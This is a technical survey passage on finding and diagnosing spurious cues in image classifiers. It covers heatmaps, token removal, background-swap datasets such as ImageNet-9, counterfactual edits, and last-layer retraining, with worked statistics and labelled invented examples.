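In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in training images and confirmed that the networks relied on them. They then tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, rankings of training images, and concept activation, which measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user defines. All three were ineffective when the user did not know which cue to look for, especially when the cue was a blurred background. Heatmaps also suggested a cue in networks that did not use one.

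*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion, that some explanations may be effective even for unknown cues. It compares explanations of networks that rely on a cue with explanations of networks that do not. If these differ, the explanations contain information about the cue. That information may still be hard to use, because someone diagnosing a classifier usually has no network without the shortcut to compare it with.

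Bacha and George show that even an improved heatmap cannot highlight a cue that is missing from the image. They trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of training images with sheep. The network learned to use the square and misclassified many sheep without it as cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, highlighted the sheep and could not show that the missing square had caused the error. Training-data attribution did reveal the cue, since the training images that most influenced the prediction were sheep with red squares, and heatmaps of those images highlighted the squares.

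If a classifier calls a bicycle a tricycle because the photograph lacks some usual sign of a bicycle, a heatmap will not show what is missing.

### Removing parts of an image in vision transformers

Another weakness of methods that hide part of an image is that the network may react to the black or grey rectangle itself. In one case, masking parts of a picture changed a ResNet-50's prediction from panda to soccer ball.

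With a vision transformer, researchers can remove part of an image without covering it with a rectangle. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) used a vision transformer that turns each of an image's 196 squares into a list of numbers called a token. Because the network can process a varying number of tokens, they could remove one at a time without replacing it. They measured each token's influence as the resulting drop in the probability of the true class.

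They then compared the influences with the box that ImageNet's annotators had drawn around the object. Their preferred measure divides the largest influence outside the box by the largest inside, so a value above 1 means that the most influential square lies outside the box. They used high values to find pictures in which a watermark influenced the classifier more than the object did.

The researchers left out images in which the box filled almost the whole picture, then applied the measure to three networks of the same design. One network learned from labels in the usual way. The other two, DINO and MAE, first learned without labels. DINO learned by matching the output of a teacher network, and MAE by filling in missing parts of images. The table gives average values for small and large objects.

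| Images | Squares in the box | Trained with labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three networks right | 1–40 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| At least one wrong | 1–40 | 1.63 | 1.47 | 1.38 |
| All three networks right | 121–160 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| At least one wrong | 121–160 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that networks rely more on cues when they make mistakes. For small objects, the values are much higher on misclassified images, but for large objects they are lower in two of the three networks. Small objects get high values partly by chance. With 10 squares inside the box and 186 outside, the most influential square is more likely to be outside even if influence is spread at random.

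The results only partly support the claim that training data matters more than training method. On images that all three networks got right, DINO's average was 0.35, compared with 0.64 for the network trained with labels and 0.68 for MAE. Yet "ping-pong ball", "puck" and "space bar" had the three highest averages in every network. The data may largely determine which classes are affected, while the training method influences how strongly they are affected.

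Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred images with high values and found that many of these values had causes other than a watermark or background. Some boxes were wrong or covered only part of the object, and some objects were barely visible. They also say they have not validated the measure against known spurious correlations. The measure only covers evidence for the true class, so tracking the probability of the wrong answer would be more informative for explaining a particular error.

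### Several cues at once

In their 2026 audit, Achara and colleagues grouped the heatmaps into patterns to separate cues that differ from image to image. One image could belong to several patterns. On CelebA, one pattern was strongly associated with errors. Of the ten images that showed it most clearly, nine were misclassified, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair.

They also tested whether such patterns help find errors in new images. They measured the error rate of each pattern on half of the test set and used it to rank the images in the other half. The top 20% of the ranking contained well over 20% of the errors, so the patterns can help people decide which images to look at first.

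Hiding the suspected cues had less consistent effects. When the researchers masked an eighth of each image where the maps indicated a shortcut, the gap between the best and worst groups shrank by 6 to 12 percentage points for a ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, but on Waterbirds it grew by 2 to 7 points. The cue in Waterbirds is the background, which fills most of the picture, so masking an eighth of the image leaves much of it visible. The maps can also mark areas that both the audited network and the one trained to recognise the cue largely ignore, and Achara and colleagues caution against reading the maps as evidence of cause.

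All of these methods produce only hypotheses, even when they agree. For example, inspecting units and removing tokens both suggested that the other keys were a cue for the class "space bar". But ImageNet also has a "typewriter keyboard" class, and some pictures in the two classes are almost identical. The classifier may be using the keys as a shortcut, or the labels may require a distinction that the pictures do not support.

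## Testing a suspected cue by changing the image

Finding out whether a classifier uses a suspected cue requires changing the cue, leaving the object alone and checking whether the answer changes. Nauta and colleagues did this with the colour patches in skin images. The experiment works for most cues that a person can name and edit, but it needs a control because the edit itself can change the answer.

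### Measuring the effect

The experiment uses n photographs and two edited versions of each. In version aᵢ of photograph i, the cue is different. Version bᵢ is the control, with a change of the same size and kind that has nothing to do with the cue. If pₖ(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class k for image x, the mean effect of the cue is

E = (1/n) Σ [pₖ(aᵢ) − pₖ(bᵢ)].

The original photographs cancel out of the formula, because the change from the original to aᵢ minus the change from the original to bᵢ leaves only the difference between aᵢ and bᵢ. Running the classifier on the originals is still useful, because the gap between its results on them and on the controls shows how much damage the editing does.

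If the classifier answered B instead of A, we should compute E for both classes. When adding a cue lowers the probability of A but does not raise that of B, the edit has made the object harder to recognise, but we still don't know why the classifier chose B. To measure the effect on accuracy, we replace pₖ with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy shows how many errors the cue causes, but it misses effects too small to change any answers, which probabilities can reveal.

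In an invented example, someone suspects that grass makes a classifier call dogs "sheep". They test the classifier on 200 photographs of dogs indoors, and it gets 180 right (90%). They then make two edited versions of each photograph, one with a meadow in place of the room and a control with a different room.

| | Right in the meadow | Wrong in the meadow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the other room | 130 | 38 | 168 |
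| Wrong in the other room | 6 | 26 | 32 |
| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 |

Accuracy is 84% in the other room and 68% in the meadow, so the meadow lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points. Accuracy in the meadow is 22 points lower than on the original photographs, but 6 of those points come from the editing.

The uncertainty depends on the photographs where the two versions give different results. With b = 38 and c = 6, the standard error of the difference is

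√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(44 − 5.12) / 200 ≈ 0.031,

and the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.9 to 22.1 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the drop. To confirm the original suspicion, we also have to look at the 38 new errors. If the classifier called most of these dogs "sheep", grass is a cue for sheep. If it called them all sorts of things, the meadow only made the dogs harder to recognise.

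This interval accounts for chance in the choice of dogs but not in the choice of meadows. If all 200 edits use the same meadow, the result may depend on something peculiar to that picture, so it is better to use many different meadows.

### Four ways to change the image

| Design | What a clear effect shows | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue | The classifier used the cue in these images | The filling leaves traces or puts the cue back |
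| Add the cue to other images | The cue can change the answer while the object is in view | The cue covers part of the object or looks out of place |
| Show the cue without the object | The cue alone is enough for the answer | The outline or size of the missing object is still visible |
| Swap cues between classes | Which one prevails when object and cue disagree | Paste edges, remains of the old background, wrong light or scale |

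Removing a cue from an image leaves a hole, and a neural network that fills holes (an inpainting model) has learned correlations of its own. When Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) removed objects from photographs for *Noise or Signal*, they avoided such models because they feared that one might add an insect when completing a damaged flower. They covered the hole with copies of a strip of the background instead.

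Adding noise is a milder way to remove information. For *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (2022), Moayeri, Pope and colleagues collected outlines of objects and their parts for about 26,000 images in ten classes, then measured how noise on the object and noise on the background affected classifiers. The comparison depends on the size of each area, because noise on a large background changes more pixels than noise on a small object.

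The easiest test is often to add the cue, for example by laying a watermark over pictures of other objects. This test needs a control, because inserting patches into the skin images lowered the detection rate even in a network trained on images without patches.

When an object is removed from an image, the shape of the gap can still reveal its class. Xiao and colleagues measured a related effect. They trained a network on objects against black, so it could learn nothing about backgrounds, and tested it on images in which they had covered the object's bounding box. It classified about 23% of them correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, probably because the size of the covered box gives some information about the class.

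These designs test different things, so one can show a clear effect when another does not. A classifier may call an empty bird feeder a hummingbird and still recognise a crow on the same feeder. In that case, the feeder is enough to produce the hummingbird label when there is no competing object, but it doesn't override the crow.

### Backgrounds in ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9 to swap backgrounds on a large scale. It contains ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test images in each. They used an algorithm called GrabCut to separate the objects from their backgrounds, then removed the worst cutouts from the test set by hand. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that they trained on unedited photographs of the nine classes.

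| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random image of the same class | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random image of a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a random image of the next class on the list | 71.2% |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | 84.1% |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with a strip of background | Unchanged | 43.6% |

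Mixed-Same is the control because its images have the same rough edges as those in Mixed-Rand, but their backgrounds still fit the class. The network's accuracy drops by 20.7 points from Original to Mixed-Rand and by 6.4 points from Original to Mixed-Same. The 14.3-point difference, which Xiao and colleagues call the BG-gap, is the part of the drop due to the class of the background. It slightly understates the effect of a wrong background, because the randomly chosen background in Mixed-Rand comes from the correct class about one time in nine.

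They checked the measure on a network trained with random backgrounds, which gave no information about the label. The network's accuracy was 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand, so the gap was practically zero.

The gap was 13 to 22 points for five networks trained on the nine classes, and 6 to 14 points for five trained on all of ImageNet. More training images made no clear difference, and training on 144 finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, so the researchers could not explain why the ImageNet networks had a smaller gap.

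Xiao and colleagues also compared each network's answers on the full image, the background alone and the object on a random background. They concluded that a network trained on a smaller set of unedited images needed the background to classify 35% of images correctly. This figure is probably too high, because they counted every failure on Mixed-Rand as a sign that the object alone was not enough. The same network lost 12 points between Original and Mixed-Same, even though the background in Mixed-Same still fitted the class. The background seemed to mislead the network in only about 3% of the unedited images, where it recognised the object on a random background but not in the original image.

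Backgrounds chosen to mislead a network cause far more errors than random ones. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network predict the background's class. A single background from an insect picture made a ResNet-50 predict "insect" for up to 52% of non-insect objects. An average over random backgrounds can therefore hide a few that cause many errors.

ImageNet-9 is of limited use for diagnosing confusions between similar classes. To test classifiers that choose among 1,000 classes, *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the classes within each broad category. A bicycle called a tricycle therefore counts as correct, since both are vehicles. Envelopes and cartons are not in the dataset. Testing such pairs requires repeating the ImageNet-9 design with the two classes in question.

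### Later models and more distant backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have smaller gaps, but progress in training does not guarantee this. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025), transformers pretrained with DINOv2 had larger gaps than standard networks trained only on ImageNet. The paper's model, which masks part of the image, had the smallest gap, 2.4 points. A small gap alone does not make a classifier good. Some ResNets trained to ignore cues also had slightly smaller gaps but were much less accurate on the individual versions of ImageNet-9.

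ImageNet-9 has only matching and mismatching backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied the degree of mismatch. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the gaps, and checked every resulting background by eye. They then pasted objects from 918 classes onto 260 of these backgrounds, which gave 953,862 test images.

To define how far apart two classes are, they used the last layers of trained classifiers. If wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights for classes i and j, the distance is

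d(i, j) = 1 − (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖),

which is small when the two lists of weights point in similar directions. They averaged this distance over ten networks, after putting the networks on a common scale, and ranked the object classes by their distance from the class that the background came from.

All 35 models tested, including convolutional networks, transformers and a version of CLIP, became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the nearest and farthest classes.

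The average drop was 14.5 points, and it was still 9.9 points after the researchers controlled for the size and position of the object and for differences in difficulty between individual backgrounds and cutouts. For 30,000 of the images, they also measured jumps in brightness and colour at the edge of the pasted object. Controlling for these changed the slope of the decline only from −0.585 to −0.583 points per 100 ranks, so paste edges explain almost none of the decline. Distant objects may also fit their scenes less well in other ways, such as lighting or viewpoint, and the controls can't rule this out.

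The result partly follows from how the distance is defined. A background that raises the score of its own class also tends to raise the scores of classes with similar weights, so it helps nearby objects more than distant ones. Distances from new linear classifiers, fitted to networks trained without labels, gave the same decline, but these classifiers had also learned from ImageNet labels. Distances based on WordNet or on the class names gave curves of a different shape. The backgrounds that seem strangest to a person may therefore not be the most harmful ones in a test.

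On some backgrounds, mostly scenes with people or buildings, accuracy instead rose with distance. Bersch and colleagues do not know why. If a test mixes both kinds of background, their effects can partly cancel in the average, so the results for each background are worth checking too.

### Small objects and objects in the corner

The effect of a background also depends on how much of the picture the object fills. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested this with Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs along their bounding boxes, filled the holes with an inpainting model and pasted the objects back at three sizes. Each object went into the centre or the top right corner, on its own background or a random one. The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, a large convolutional network that did best overall. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images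 was 85.9%.

| Object's share of the image | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, own background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 20.2% | 50.1% | 15.0% |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 50.8% | 70.1% | 46.5% |
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 67.4% | 76.5% | 60.9% |

When the object is in the centre, a random background lowers accuracy by 12 points if the object fills a quarter of the image and by 39 points if it fills a sixteenth. Moving the object to the corner lowers accuracy by 3 to 10 points. A test on large, centred objects can therefore miss a cue that has a large effect when the object is small.

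Cues don't account for all of the 39 points. An object's own background also matches it in light and colour, and the experiment has no equivalent of Mixed-Same to separate the effect of this match from the effect of the background's class. Some random backgrounds also still contain the object they were named after, and a classifier that names this object has not used a cue. These objects remain because the researchers could only remove those that had a bounding box.

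How objects are cut out also makes a large difference. In a second run, Fatima and colleagues cut along a segmentation model's outlines instead of along the boxes. With the largest objects in the centre, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 55.2% on the original background and from 55.9% to 31.3% on random ones. They attribute the drop to poor outlines, especially for small and thin objects such as insects. Boxes have the opposite flaw because they include some of the old background.

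They also chose backgrounds that were especially likely to mislead, from classes such as "volleyball" and "canoe" that ConvNeXt-Base could often recognise with the object removed. They pasted nine breeds of dog and a box turtle onto these backgrounds. When the object was in the corner and filled a quarter of the image, ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy was 17.0%, compared with 79.8% on the original backgrounds. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, which was not used to choose the backgrounds, fell from 78.6% to 28.6%, so the drop was not due only to weaknesses of ConvNeXt-Base.

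Unedited photographs provide similar evidence. In 2022, Mazda Moayeri, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi published Hard ImageNet, which provides object outlines for 15 ImageNet classes with strong cues. They attribute the strength of the cues to objects that are small and off-centre. Across all of ImageNet, Fatima and colleagues found that ConvNeXt-Base was better at naming a missing object in classes where objects tend to be small and off-centre, though the correlation was weak.

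### Photographs that contain only the cue

Researchers can avoid editing by using real photographs that show the cue without the object, but it is hard to know which cues to look for and to find enough photographs of them. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) solved both problems in *Spurious Features Everywhere* with class-wise neural principal components.

For each training image of class k, the method multiplies every unit of the representation by its weight in the last layer, which gives the list

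ψₖ(x) = (wₖ₁h₁(x), wₖ₂h₂(x), …).

Principal component analysis then finds the directions v₁, v₂, … in which these lists vary most from image to image. Component l contributes

αₗ(x) = s(vₗ) · [vₗ · (ψₖ(x) − ψ̄ₖ)]

to the score, where ψ̄ₖ is the average list for the class and s(vₗ) is the sum of the entries of vₗ. All the contributions together add up to the class score, apart from a constant. A component can pick out a group of training images with something in common, such as hummingbirds at a feeder, even when no single unit responds to it.

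Neuhaus and colleagues used the components as follows:

1. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, compute the 128 components of each class that vary most.
2. For each component, start from a plain grey image and alter it to increase αₗ. Keep the ten components whose altered images the network assigns to the class most confidently.
3. Show a person the altered image, the five training images with the highest αₗ, and heatmaps. Mark the component as a cue if they mainly show something other than the object.
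4. Sort the nine million photographs of Open Images, a public collection, by αₗ, and look near the top for images without the object that classifiers still assign to the class.

One person labelled all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 cues in 233 classes remained, including a forest for "mountain bike", graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves for "koala".

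The best-known example is the bird feeder, which is fully visible in 15% of the training images of hummingbirds and partly visible in another 15%. Four networks, including three ordinary ones of different designs, labeled photographs of feeders without any bird "hummingbird". They gave the same label to some photographs of bees on a feeder. The bee photographs are stronger evidence than the empty feeders because ImageNet has a class for bees. It has none for bird feeders, so a classifier has to mislabel an empty feeder.

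The researchers built Spurious ImageNet from 100 of the cues, with 75 photographs for each. They included a photograph only if two people agreed that it showed the cue and not the object, and at least two of the four networks misclassified it. They scored classifiers by AUC, which here is the chance that a real test image of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a photograph with only the cue. A perfect score is 1.

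| Training data | Classifier | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.630 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ViT-B, a vision transformer | 0.850 |
| Full ImageNet, then 1,000 classes | ConvNeXt-L | 0.910 |
| Full ImageNet, then 1,000 classes | ViT-B | 0.917 |

None of the 25 models trained only on the 1,000 classes scored above 0.882. Training first on the full ImageNet helped, perhaps because that dataset has classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus. Some cues were still strong, such as a US flag for "flagpole" and a shopfront for "bookshop".

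The photographs were included in the dataset partly because networks misclassified them, so these scores don't show how often a classifier would fail on feeders in general. The selection also puts the four networks used for it, and probably closely related networks, at a disadvantage.

Real photographs have no paste edges, but they give up some of the control that editing provides. Many of the hummingbird photographs from Open Images showed red flowers, and feeders often have parts that imitate flowers. The photographs alone can't separate the effect of the feeder from that of the red colour. For that, someone would have to repaint the feeder and run the paired test. (The components also allow a repair called SpuFix, which subtracts the cue's contribution from the score.)

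### Counterfactual images

In all these experiments, a person chooses a change to the image and then checks the classifier's answer. To make a counterfactual image, a program starts from a chosen different answer and searches for a small, realistic change that makes the classifier give it. If the program changes the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" by raising the corners of the mouth, the classifier probably uses the smile. If the program gets that answer by changing something else, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) treats this as a possible sign of a shortcut.

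The change has to be visible and, ideally, limited to one property. Tiny, noise-like changes can also alter a classifier's prediction, but they do not show which property the classifier relies on. Many methods therefore use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to keep the edited image realistic.

The search can reveal cues that nobody had thought to test. *DocVCE* (2025) applied it to two collections of scanned documents and found that adding or deleting an identification number was sometimes enough to change the predicted document type. Earlier work with heatmaps had already pointed to these numbers.

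Someone still has to judge whether the change affects the object or a cue. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) let a person compare each image with its altered version, and also tried an automatic rule. The rule needs a mask M with the value 1 on pixels of the object and −1 elsewhere. It computes

Σ |x − x̃| · M

over all pixels, where x̃ is the altered image. A negative sum means that most of the change lies outside the object. The rule would fail for a cue on the object itself, such as a watermark printed across it.

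Some methods of this kind are unsuitable for finding cues. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) holds spurious properties fixed during the search so that the result explains the classifier's answer through core features. It could therefore miss a classifier's heavy reliance on a cue.

Even a convincing counterfactual is weaker evidence than a planned experiment. The program stops when it finds an edit that changes the classifier's prediction, and it may have tried many that did not. The image generator can also alter several features at once because they appeared together in its training data. It is safer to use the counterfactual to identify a possible cue, then make the same edit in a new set of photographs and compare the results with a control.

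### Pixels that mean nothing to people

Some patterns that classifiers use have no name, which makes them hard to test in any of these ways. In 2021, Brandon Carter and others reported that networks trained on CIFAR-10 could classify images confidently when 95% of each image was masked, even though people could not recognise anything in the remaining pixels. The researchers called this overinterpretation. The pixels were unaltered parts of the original images, unlike the artificial noise added to mislead a network.

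Like other shortcuts, these patterns also work on the dataset's own test images, so test accuracy cannot reveal them. The experiment shows that the few pixels are enough for the network to produce its answer, but not that they are necessary. Testing this would require removing those pixels from the full image and comparing the result with removing the same number of other pixels.

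## Telling a last-layer fault from a fault in the representation

Editing an image can show that a cue changes a classifier's answer, but not whether the fault is in the last layer or the representation. The misleading cue usually comes from the training data, but finding it there does not show which part needs repair, because biased data can distort the last layer, the representation or both. The location matters because refitting the last layer takes minutes, while improving the representation usually means retraining the whole network.

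### Three faults with the same symptom

Suppose a classifier has to choose between classes A and B. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so let w be the last layer's weights for A minus its weights for B. In a simplified picture, the representation of an image is

h(x) = c·u + a·v + noise,

where u is the direction in which the core feature moves the representation and v is the direction for the cue. The number c is +1 if the object belongs to A and −1 if it belongs to B, and a is +1 or −1 depending on which class the cue points to. Apart from a constant, the difference between the scores is

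w · h(x) = c(w · u) + a(w · v) + noise.

When the cue and the object disagree, the cue tends to win if w · v is larger than w · u. Three faults can cause this:

- The core feature is underweighted. It stands out clearly from the noise, but the last layer gives more weight to the cue. A different w would correct the errors.
- The core feature is missing. The vector u is zero, or so short that the noise hides it, and no choice of w can help.
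- The core feature is mixed with something else. The vectors u and v point in nearly the same direction, so any w that responds to the object also responds to the cue. A feature of another class can take the place of the cue here.

The harm from mixing depends on the angle θ between the unit vectors u and v. Weights that ignore the cue must be perpendicular to v, and if they also have length 1, their response to the core feature is at most sin θ. Larger weights increase the response and the noise by the same factor. The table gives the best accuracy of a last layer that ignores the cue, when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction.

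| Angle between core feature and cue | Remaining core signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00 | 97.7% |
| 60° | 0.87 | 95.8% |
| 30° | 0.50 | 84.1% |
| 10° | 0.17 | 63.6% |
| 0° | 0 | 50.0% |

The core feature is as strong when its direction is 10 degrees from the cue's as when it is 90 degrees away, but at 10 degrees a last layer that has to ignore the cue can't use most of it.

A single unit can respond to both the object and the cue even when the last layer can separate them. If one unit computes c + a and another computes c − a, where c depends only on the object and a only on the cue, the last layer can add them to get 2c, which removes the cue. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) looked for a linear transformation that collects the core features in one part of the representation. For every network tested, linear models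 fitted to that part had much better worst-group accuracy, so a linear transformation could undo at least some of the mixing.

### Superposition

The superposition hypothesis, that networks represent more features than their representation has dimensions, offers one reason why harmful mixing might be common. A space with 2,048 dimensions can hold only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, so any further features must overlap with others. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the features' directions as nearly orthogonal. Reading out one feature then also picks up a little of every overlapping feature present in the same image, which researchers call interference.

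With only two features, a last layer can avoid interference if its weights are perpendicular to the cue. With more features than dimensions, weights that avoid interference from one feature may still be affected by another. For example, if three features are spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, weights that ignore one still respond to both of the others.

Whether interference does harm also depends on what reads the representation. Suppose a single number stores two features as f₁ − f₂, where the features are never negative and rarely occur together. Keeping only positive values recovers f₁ almost perfectly, and keeping only negative ones recovers f₂, but a linear reader cannot separate the values this way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that for two features in one dimension, every linear reader leaves at least half of each feature's variance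 unexplained, while a reader with a simple nonlinear step approaches perfect recovery as the features become rarer. A classifier's last layer is linear, so the representation can contain information that no last layer can extract. For diagnosis, this counts as a fault in the representation.

The support for the hypothesis comes largely from toy models, where researchers know what the features are. They usually don't know the features in a trained image classifier. Shi and colleagues note that neurons that respond to several unrelated things, often cited as evidence of superposition, also appear when perfectly separate directions are rotated away from the individual neurons. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for extracting features, rewrite a representation as a combination of a few learned directions. On several common tests, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random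 starting values scored close to fully trained ones. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* adds that researchers have hardly explored how to measure superposition. Superposition is a possible explanation for a mixed fault, but it is hard to confirm in a particular network.

### Mixing by average pooling

Convolutional networks mix features in a simpler way. Their last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, which are grids that record how strongly a pattern appears at each position. Global average pooling then replaces each grid with its average, which becomes one entry of h(x). If a map responds to a bird in one place and to water in another, the average combines both responses.

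Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured this on Dominoes, a family of artificial datasets with a handwritten digit above a second picture, like the digits and vehicles that Shah and colleagues used. The digit was the cue and the lower picture determined the label. For each image, they replaced the lower picture with another and recorded the change in the network's output, E_core. They did the same for the digit, which gave E_cue. The core share is the average of

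E_core / (E_core + E_cue)

over all images. Within most feature maps, both halves of the image had an effect, but single positions usually responded to only one half. Pooling discarded that separation. The table shows the core share for the final output.

| Network | Core share |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9% |
| New last layer | 81.6% |
| New last layer and one additional layer after pooling | 83.0% |
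| New last layer and retrained final convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| New last layer and learned weighting of positions instead of the average | 95.2% |
| Ordinary training without the correlation | 95.6% |

Refitting the last layer removed less than half of the digit's excess influence. Adding another layer after pooling barely helped, even though it gave the new classifier more freedom, while learning a weighting of positions before pooling removed nearly all of the excess. This suggests that the missing information was about location. Dominoes is an easy case for the weighting because the digit and the object occupy separate halves of the image. A cue that overlaps the object, such as a watermark across it, would be harder to separate by position.

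### Refitting the last layer as a test

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced a method, deep feature reweighting, that also works as a diagnostic test. If a new last layer on the same frozen representation can correct the errors, the information was there and the old last layer did not use it properly. The test goes as follows:

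1. Set aside test images from the conflict group, with labels that someone has checked.
2. Collect other images that the network has not trained on, with equal numbers from every group, so that the cue does not predict the label.
3. Run these images through the frozen network and store their representations.
4. Fit a new last layer to the stored representations by logistic regression.
5. Train a reference network of the same design, from the same starting weights, on data without the correlation.
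6. Compare the accuracy of the old last layer, the new last layer and the reference network on the test images.

Kirichenko and colleagues kept every image of the smallest group and drew the same number from each of the others. They repeated the fit on ten such random selections and averaged the weights. They also used a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero, and chose its strength on half of the balanced data.

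Consider two invented classifiers, both with 60% accuracy in the conflict group.

| Old last layer | New last layer | Trained without the correlation | Likely location of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 93% | Last layer |
| 60% | 64% | 93% | Representation |

A simple way to compare them is the share of the possible improvement that the new last layer achieves,

(new − old) / (reference − old).

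The fraction is 30/33, or 91%, for one classifier and 4/33, or 12%, for the other. The reference network is essential because it shows how many of the errors the correlation explains. If it reached only 66%, the correlation would explain few of them, and the cause might be small objects, wrong labels or classes that are too similar.

A result of 60, 64 and 93% means the fault is in the representation, but it doesn't show whether the core feature is missing or mixed with the cue. To find out, one can remove the cue from both the balanced and test images and refit the last layer again. If accuracy rises to about 90%, the core feature was present but mixed with the cue. If it stays near 64%, the core feature is probably missing or too faint. Like any experiment with altered images, this test needs controls for damage caused by the editing.

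A poor result can also come from having too few images. With 100 conflict images, an accuracy of 64% has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points, so an improvement from 60% to 64% may be chance. The balanced set may also be too small. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so balancing all four groups leaves 532 images for a representation with 2,048 entries. Refitting the last layer on a quarter, half and all of the balanced images shows whether accuracy is still rising. If it is, the classifier may need more images rather than a new representation.

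The images used to refit the last layer must be new to the network, because a representation can separate memorised photographs without separating new ones. Kirichenko and colleagues got much better results with held-out images than with reused training images.

A further control, refitting the last layer on data with the original imbalance, separates the effect of balanced data from that of refitting itself. Earlier work had reported that even such a refit improves worst-group accuracy. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) examined these reports in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* and found that the balance of the held-out data mattered. A new last layer brought no improvement when the groups had the same proportions as in training, and a large improvement when the proportions were more even. They had first suspected neural collapse, in which the representations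 of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point, but in their experiments it did not seem to occur within the usual length of training.

Refitting on held-out images that keep the original correlation should therefore give about 60% again. If it gives much more, the old last layer had a fault other than relying on the cue.

### Evidence for faults in the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues used Waterbirds to measure how well ordinary networks had learned to recognise the birds themselves. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of the dataset with different correlations between bird type and background, then tested it on the usual images and on the same birds against plain grey.

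| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, usual images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to label | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches label in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches label in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With the background removed, the network that had never seen a conflict image did about as well as the one trained on balanced data. Even its original last layer could classify the birds, so the representation contained the core feature. Refitting the last layer confirmed this on the standard dataset, raising worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.9% of the network trained on balanced backgrounds. These figures follow the same pattern as the invented case of 60, 90 and 93%.

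Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the scores for a Waterbirds image were approximately the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. In terms of the earlier formula, the last layer adds c(w · u) and a(w · v), and the refit changes how much each term contributes to the score.

Low accuracy in a conflict group does not always come from the correlation in the most recent training set. The network in the last row of the table was trained only on birds against grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned the link between background and label from Waterbirds. Yet its worst-group accuracy on the usual images was just 75.2%. It may have already learned associations from ImageNet, or the unfamiliar backgrounds may have made the birds harder to recognise.

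Dominoes is a harder test because Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on it without pretraining. Each image had a zero or one at the top as the cue, and below it a handwritten seven or nine, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the cue always matched the label in training, the networks relied on it completely and got 0% accuracy in the worst group. Yet a logistic regression on the frozen representation distinguished seven from nine and coat from dress with high accuracy. When the cue matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the regression distinguished all three pairs almost as well as a network trained on the lower pictures alone.

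The exception was cars and trucks with a perfect correlation, the combination Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate extreme simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues measured what the networks used for their answers, while Kirichenko and colleagues measured what could be read from the representation, and the two can differ widely. But some core features in Dominoes are also easy, and the difference between a seven and a nine could be readable from the representation of a network that never learned to use it. Kirichenko and colleagues report comparing the results with a baseline to check that the networks had learned something non-trivial.

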